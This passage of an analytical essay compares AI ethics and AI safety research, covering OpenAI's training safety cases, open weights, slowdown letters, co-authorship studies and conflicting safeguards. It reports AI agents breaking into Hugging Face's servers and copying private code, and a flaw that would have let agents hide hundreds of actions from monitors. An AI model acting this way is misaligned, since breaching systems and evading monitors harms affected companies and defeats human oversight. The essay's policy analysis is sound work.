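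Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review each safety case, and any of them can veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of training answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should store agents' transcripts in a form nobody can alter and track whether models recognise tests. The guidelines don't cover release to customers.

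*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases are normally about whether to deploy a system. Applying them to training avoids one of Khlaaf's objections, that a general-purpose product has too many uses for anyone to analyse, because a training run takes place on known machines with known connections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and believed in training frontier models without live internet access.

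These changes should make another break-in less likely, but they don't answer the objection about independence. Every manager with a veto works for OpenAI, which loses money when a model is late. Outside reviewers have already found problems that OpenAI's staff missed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

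### Open weights

A developer can impose safeguards only while it controls the model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and some companies publish them so that anyone can download the model, run it and change it. A company that hosts its own model can close the account of a customer who uses it to write ransomware, but someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing such requests, and nobody can take their copy back. Existential-risk researchers also worry about published weights because a dangerous system is much harder to correct when an unknown number of people are running it.

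The main argument for open weights is that closed models concentrate power. If three companies run all the capable models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price, and outside researchers need their permission to examine the models' internals. With open weights, a hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and a sociologist can test for bias without asking the vendor. Critch is concerned about a small group controlling very capable AI, so existential-risk researchers have a reason to take this argument seriously too.

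The July break-in intensified the dispute. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* describes Silicon Valley as divided, with prominent industry figures jointly defending open-weight models. The incident gives little support to either side, because keeping the attacking models' weights private didn't prevent the attack, but it meant OpenAI could cut off the agents when it found them.

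The case for restricting an open release depends largely on what the model adds to what people can already get. Publishing a model that writes convincing spam makes little difference if a dozen others do it equally well. The first open model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus would be different, because no later law could withdraw it. This favours testing each model before publication with its safeguards removed, as a criminal would use it, over a general rule for or against open weights. OpenAI wants international standards to cover both open and closed models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. This is reasonable, though OpenAI would also benefit from rules that burdened its open competitors.

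### Resilience or restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that extinction probabilities can guide policy, think restricting access to AI models is generally the wrong approach. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare such restrictions to nuclear non-proliferation and argue that they will fail as more people become able to build capable models. They also argue that restrictions concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if the few protected systems share a fault. They recommend building resilience instead, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whichever model causes it.

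One of their examples is fraudulent email. A model that writes a polite request to pay an invoice lacks the information to distinguish an accountant from a thief. An email filter can detect that the message came from a new address and went to 10,000 people, so it can better stop the fraud. Resilience also protects against models from foreign companies and criminals who would ignore any restriction.

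The July incident provides some support for this view. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, but only after the agents had copied private code. Hugging Face's defences limited the damage but did not prevent it.

Existential-risk researchers reply that resilience assumes a society can recover. A bank can refund a stolen payment and update its software, but nobody can vaccinate eight billion people before an engineered virus reaches them. Defenders also need time to fix flaws before attackers find them. When OpenAI had agents attack its own defences, the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web's software uses. The Brotli project had corrected the mistake in its source code in February but had not released a new version, so ordinary users remained vulnerable until OpenAI reported the flaw. Criminals with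 the same model on the same day could have found it too.

Restricted access can therefore help build resilience if defenders use the delay. If repairing the most important software takes 60 days and defenders get a new model 45 days before everyone else, attackers have 15 days to exploit the flaws instead of 60. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against permanent restrictions. A head start lasts only until another developer catches up, and the company may not give one to the small firms and public hospitals that need it most.

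### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. In *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, Metz and Ghaffary list Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among the signatories.

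CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) described the employees' open letter as a request to slow AI down. TheZvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked only for the ability to slow AI down later. This made the letter easier to sign for people who disagreed about how near the danger was.

One signatory was Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher known for her work on the social harms of language models. She wrote that a "mindless race" without assurances on governance, safety or the public interest would prevent society from introducing AI intentionally. Her reason doesn't depend on extinction, so someone in responsible AI can support pacing for the field's own reasons, though her signature isn't evidence that most of the field does.

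The heads of the companies went further in September. Amodei wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). The newspaper reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public and feared that an agreement to slow down could break competition law. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month but resumed on 1 October.

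On 30 November both companies published proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He set out five principles for legislation, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises:

- Developers assess the risks of training and internal use as well as of release.
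- Public agencies or licensed outsiders test the models.
- Independent evaluators work inside companies with the same access as employees.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve later ones.
- The authorities can block training or use if a model's abilities pass set limits and its safeguards haven't kept up.

Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also try its own 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. The shorter period fits his argument that companies need a common rule, and shows that a company will do little without one.

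OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Its leaders would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control by building it, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To set the limits they suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. If a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually appear, its perplexity is:

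(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, perplexity is 4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it had four equally likely choices each time. Lower scores are better. Unlike a count of training operations, perplexity reflects better methods as well as bigger computers. But Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

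Khlaaf and Myers West wrote before these proposals, but their objection still applies. Amodei would give public authorities the power to block a model, which is a real concession. OpenAI says society should decide how far AI may go, but doesn't explain how society would do so. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise companies for using competition with China to justify lower standards. Amodei instead uses that competition to argue for stricter controls on chip exports, so that American companies have enough of a lead to be careful, but his argument still makes caution conditional on staying ahead.

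Some politicians think a slowdown is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports on a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. American legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, this makes a safety law more likely.

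None of these proposals would do much about the CV-ranking tool. The software firm could keep selling a version built on last year's model, and the supermarket could keep rejecting women with career gaps.

### Remedies that both sides can support

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that papers on AI ethics and AI safety share a concern about transparency and inadequate governance. Several remedies would serve both, though they would work differently for a hiring tool and a frontier training run:

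| Remedy | Hiring tool | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Outsiders check whether equally qualified people get similar scores | Evaluators look for ways that agents could avoid the monitors |
| Incident reporting | The chain reports that the tool wrongly rejected a group of applicants | The developer reports an escape, even if it hurt nobody |
| Whistleblower protection | An engineer can disclose test results that her firm ignored | A researcher can disclose that managers restarted an unsafe run |
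| Liability | Rejected applicants can sue | A company can sue if agents break into its servers |

Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential database of near misses, modelled on aviation's, and interdisciplinary bodies that would audit models and try to replicate companies' claims. The database would already have incidents to record. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If every developer had to report such cases in a common format, researchers could begin to find out whether escapes become more frequent as models improve.

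The details of a law can still exclude one side's concerns. SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers, so an engineer who found that a model discriminated would have to rely on other laws for protection. Liability is better suited to harms like discrimination than to extinction. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the new safety rules, which would help an applicant rejected by a discriminatory model. But liability is a poor deterrent to extinction, because no court would be left to award damages and no company could pay them. For liability to deter the worst risks, legislators would have to penalise near misses or require insurance in advance.

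Other remedies can't be combined. A country can't permanently ban superintelligence and also let companies build it once they have adequate safeguards. If a country required separate approval for every use, as Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft certification suggests, companies could no longer sell agents for whatever task a customer thinks of. The choice over open weights is unusual because a government can't reverse publication once it has allowed it. A government that keeps a model closed can still allow publication a year later, although by then a few companies may have gained a lead that competitors can't overcome.

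## How far apart the communities are, and attempts to join them

Two studies of published papers suggest that the two camps mostly don't know each other's work, which makes it harder to design remedies that suit both. The studies sort papers into "AI ethics" and "AI safety", which only roughly match responsible AI and existential-risk research. Much of the "AI safety" work is technical, such as keeping a model reliable on unfamiliar data, and is done by people who may have no opinion about extinction. One of the studies takes some of its papers from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an earlier review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh in which few papers dealt with extinction.

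### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "disparate impact". They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 9.5% matched terms from both lists.

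They report that, among the 4,564 people with at least two papers each, 83.1% of collaborations on papers stayed within one community. Only about half would have if people had chosen co-authors without regard to community.

It is probably smaller than the figure suggests, though, because 51% of these authors had matched terms from both lists. A "pure" safety author and a "pure" ethics author can't have written a paper together in this dataset, since the paper would count towards both their records. Every collaboration across the divide must therefore involve at least one mixed author, and the calculation seems to have assigned each mixed author to one side. Among safety researchers, 73.5% of collaborations stayed inside the community, and among ethics researchers 68.2% did. For each collaboration across the divide, that makes 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within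 ethics. The overall share is then:

(2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the published figure exactly, so there can't be a third group. Someone with three papers on reward hacking and one on racial bias was probably counted as a safety author. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one subject, but many of those people must have worked on both.

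Roytburg and Miller also argue that the link between the communities depends on very few people. A chain of co-authors can connect two authors, and the best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. (The abstract attributes this to 5% of papers, but the results table counts authors.) When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%. Well-connected people would lie on most of the chains however one divided this network, so the result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

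As further evidence of fragility, they report that removing the 100 best-connected authors eliminates every chain that runs through the top 1%. But the top 1% is only about 46 people, all among the 100 removed, so no such chain could remain.

The better evidence of distance is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. But the figure for two ethics researchers is even lower, at 15.0%. Ethics may be more a collection of small groups that seldom write together than a single community. Roytburg and Miller also don't compare this divide with those between other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, so it is hard to tell whether it is unusual.

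### Who responds to whom

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what the papers contain. They combined 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, drawn from their earlier review and from 35 research groups and companies. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 for how directly it engages with the other field's positions, and again for how far it brings the two fields together. Papers that scored 3 or 4 counted as high. Nineteen papers had no full text available, and the rest divided as follows:

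| | Brings the fields together little | Brings them together a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Engages little** | Disengagement: 3,373 | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 |
| **Engages a lot** | Radical confrontation: 32 | Critical bridging: 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of papers, and a paper falls into this category if it doesn't discuss the tensions between the communities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss them, which makes the figure sound worse than it is. Someone writing about how a robot arm can avoid hitting people, for example, has little reason to mention hiring software.

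Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (26 ethics papers, 6 safety papers). Raji and colleagues, for example, argue that fears of losing control assume AI works better than it does. Safety papers were more likely to build on both fields (38 safety papers, 21 ethics papers).

The study counted papers and excluded forums, interviews and social media, so it would miss hostility expressed elsewhere and doesn't show that ethics researchers are the more hostile side. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that people worried about extinction have dismissed ethics researchers' concerns as dumb or as mere arguments about status. It also reports that some of them went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they rejected the risk of uncontrollable AI. The questioners may have thought this normal, but the people they questioned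 felt interrogated.

The classification is also rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves to check the model. Their agreement with it was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement. When their score differed from the model's, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if they found the reasons justified, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. They may have been correcting their own mistakes, but the final scores are no longer an independent check.

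The sample included only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers that the model had initially classified as disengaged. If the model misclassified 2% of the full group, it missed about 67 papers, more than the 59 bridging papers it found. Few papers probably engage seriously with the other field, but the exact number of bridging papers is uncertain.

### What they have in common

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by subject and found several concerns that both fields share:

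- AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain
- unreliable benchmarks
- secrecy about training data
- models that fail when conditions change
- malicious use
- weak governance

Researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same research. An ethics researcher may want a rejected borrower to learn what she could change to get a loan, while a safety researcher traces calculations inside a model to predict what it will do next.

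Evaluation is probably the best place for joint work. Of the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters of those from each field question what tests of AI can establish. Both fields have raised problems of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure, and one safety paper found that a tool meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true might only detect whether the sentence contains a negation.

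The two fields rarely engage with each other on engineering questions. None of the 91 bridging or confronting papers dealt with making models robust to attacks and unfamiliar inputs, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. The 91 papers are mostly about which values AI should serve and who should govern it.

Neither study was designed to sample the specialist journals and conferences where safety engineers publish, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection includes a few such papers. The studies therefore can't show how close engineers are to either camp. Researchers such as Dobbe and Rismani have combined hazard analysis with sociology, so a wider count might show stronger ties between responsible AI and safety work than these figures suggest, though it might also show that some engineers don't know of FAccT.

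### Existential risk without a takeover

Some researchers try to join the camps by arguing that present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system escapes control and kills everyone. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks gradually weaken a society's institutions, until a shock that the society could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

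On the view that existential risk can build up gradually, someone studying election misinformation may also be studying existential risk. But the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which excludes gradual ones.

The difficult part of the accumulative argument is explaining why societies wouldn't repair the damage. Suppose a society's ability to withstand shocks starts at 100 points. AI removes d points a year, and each year institutions repair a fraction r of the accumulated damage, D. The damage stops growing when repairs equal new harm:

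r × D = d, so D = d/r

If AI removes 3 points a year from a society that starts at 100, and institutions repair 10% of the damage each year, the damage levels off at 30 points and the society stays at 70. If AI also weakens the courts, newspapers and agencies that make the repairs, and the repair rate falls to 4%, the damage reaches 75 points and the society falls to 25. Collapse therefore requires harm that keeps growing or that damages people's ability to recover.

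Researchers could look for this by checking whether banks, hospitals or election officials take longer to recover from each successive incident. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical threshold lies, which makes it hard to tell a society close to collapse from one that is merely worse off.

Even if both camps accepted both kinds of risk, they could still disagree about how to spend money. Stronger newspapers and courts might prevent an accumulative catastrophe but do little to stop a system already copying itself between computers. The distinction gives the camps a common vocabulary, but they would still have to estimate how likely each kind of catastrophe is.

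"Gradual disempowerment" is the related idea that people could lose control without any collapse. Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have practical reasons to care what people want. If AI did most of this work, those reasons would weaken, even if every system did exactly what its owner intended. For example, a tax office might automate its audits, then its appeals, and then the drafting of its rules. Each step could save money, and by the time voters objected, the office might have no staff left who could do the work.

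This scenario combines the outcome that existential-risk researchers fear with the causes that sociologists study. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly describe permanent political disempowerment as a scaled-up version of harms to democracy that researchers already investigate.

People's influence doesn't come only from being useful, however. Most pensioners have stopped working, but politicians try not to offend them because they vote. A defender of the scenario could reply that votes matter only because officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result, and AI might replace those people too. The danger is therefore greatest if automation reaches the institutions that enforce the law. Comparing places that automated quickly in the past with places that automated slowly could show whether workers lost political influence, but not whether the loss would be permanent.

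### Sociotechnical safety

In *Science* in 2023, Lazar and Nelson argued that only a sociotechnical approach to AI safety could limit the dangers of both current and more advanced AI. They observed that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

Curtis, Iyer and colleagues turned this general idea into fifteen research proposals in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. Most of the discussions behind them took place at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. The proposals include studying AI accidents in their social setting, designing liability rules, and running experiments on which forms of public deliberation help people agree on how to govern AI. For example, a citizens' assembly could discuss what a widely used model should refuse to do. Software could combine the members' preferences,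 but Curtis and colleagues point out that no formula can determine whose preferences should count, how to measure them, or how to combine them.

Curtis and colleagues left out some of the workshop's ideas because they had little support or nobody was available to develop them. They also left out ideas that didn't involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing the structure of companies. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but sociologists often think those changes matter most. People from different backgrounds may find it easier to agree on a study of company power than on a plan to reduce it. Curtis and colleagues recognise this problem and want public deliberation to have real control over decisions, so that companies can't use it for "democracy washing".

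Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded sociotechnical AI safety from their comparison because they found it unclear what the term means in practice. Their results suggest that some safety researchers have adopted the term without much of the thinking behind it. More safety papers placed ethical concerns alongside their own than engaged with ethics researchers' arguments. One test of a paper that calls itself sociotechnical is whether its study of people changed the technical work, as when interviews with nurses lead a team to redesign an alarm. A benchmark paper that only adds a paragraph about "social context" at the end probably doesn't meet that test.

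### A single field for all harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would remove the boundary between the communities altogether. They define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI, which would include studies of biased hiring, stolen data and rogue AI. They want these researchers to publish in the same places and companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

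Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that present harms and future catastrophes often have the same causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. A definition of AI safety limited to future catastrophes would also leave out much ordinary safety research, which consists of experiments on current models. They also reject treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, since that would exclude philosophical arguments about power-seeking and proposals to license developers.

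One objection is that a broader field would spend less on preventing catastrophe. Proponents reply that it would fund each project on its merits, so work on catastrophic risk would receive priority if it reduced harm most, though they suspect that other work would reduce harm more.

This reply assumes that a funding committee can compare merits across the whole field. To choose between repairing benefit software and studying loss of control over AI, its members would need to agree on the probability of extinction and on what they owe to people already known to have been harmed. The camps already disagree about both, and a common definition would move that argument from public letters to the funding committee. Specialist committees at least know how to judge the work they review.

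The definition also excludes much responsible AI research on power, legitimacy and justice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge, that research often doesn't aim to reduce harm. A merged field that funded only harm reduction might support little work on what a state owes people like Brian Russell, who was falsely accused of fraud because of Michigan's software.

### Reasons to stay separate

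Separate communities can catch each other's mistakes. Suppose two teams inspect a system, each misses 20% of its hazards, and their mistakes are independent. Both will overlook the same hazard only 4% of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

If two inspection teams merged into a larger team that missed 10% of hazards, each inspection would be better than before, but more hazards would go unnoticed overall. The advantage of separate teams disappears if they make the same mistakes, which becomes more likely when they attend the same conferences and learn the same methods.

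Specialists in different fields would explain the break-in at Hugging Face differently, which shows the value of separate starting points. But somebody has to read all their findings, because independence achieves very little if the team that discovers a hazard never tells the team that could fix it. This supports exchanging results more than it supports merging departments.

Communities can also share a label while still disagreeing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may use another community's concerns as rhetorical cover while keeping their own methods and priorities. Britain's AI Safety Institute initially worked on both bias and loss of control, but this did not protect the work on bias when ministers changed the institute's priorities.

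Some people reject attempts to bring the two communities together because they don't think both sides deserve equal credit. They are probably a minority, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI*. Others support such attempts on conditions. For example, some ethics researchers want the existential-risk camp to acknowledge that talking about extinction benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. An existential-risk researcher could accept that without changing her estimate of the danger, but she might be less willing to agree that she should therefore stop talking about it.

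Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on particular problems, without claiming that the communities must share a philosophy. They accept that some disagreements will remain and that confrontation is sometimes useful. Even confrontation may leave some common ground. In the 163 coexisting, bridging and confronting papers, the language model recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies. Only about 17 were outright rejections, and roughly a quarter were acceptances with conditions. Nobody independently checked the model's coding, but the pattern suggests that researchers disagree more about when a safeguard works than about whether to use it.

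### When safeguards conflict

A safeguard against one harm can cause another. For example, Weidinger and colleagues reported in 2021 that methods for reducing toxic speech had biased language models against marginalised groups, a finding that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote.

A filter for abusive text can unintentionally make a model worse for the people it is meant to protect. Suppose a developer has a million harmless sentences in standard English and 10,000 in a minority dialect whose speakers are among the people most often insulted. The filter wrongly removes 2% of the standard sentences and 10% of the dialect ones, perhaps because it mistakes unfamiliar slang for insults. The developer loses about 2.1% of the harmless text overall, which may seem acceptable for a less abusive model, but the model will probably understand the dialect's speakers less well.

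Technical safeguards can also conflict with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a 2021 proof that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either goal alone. Monitoring can conflict with privacy too. OpenAI's guidelines call for unalterable transcripts, which help investigators after an escape, but a company that kept them for agents handling medical records would have more trouble deleting a patient's details on request.

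Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study systematically how such safeguards interact and who suffers when they do. An experiment could train the same model four times: with no safeguard, with a toxicity filter, with a method for reducing errors on minority dialects, and with both. Researchers would then measure abuse and the error rate for each group of speakers. If E is the error rate for dialect speakers, the extra error from combining the safeguards is:

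(E with both − E with the dialect method) − (E with the filter − E with neither)

A positive result would mean that the filter does more damage when the developer also uses the dialect method. Testing each safeguard alone would not reveal this, and a team responsible for only one would have little reason to test them together.

Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to talk it out of its restrictions and to treat groups fairly. This would make it harder for a company to advertise success on one measure while failing the other. The benchmark should report the two results separately, because in a combined score, strong security could offset poor treatment of some users. Somebody would also have to set the pass marks, and ethics and safety researchers could agree on every measurement but still disagree about how much worse a model may perform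 for dialect speakers in return for less abuse.
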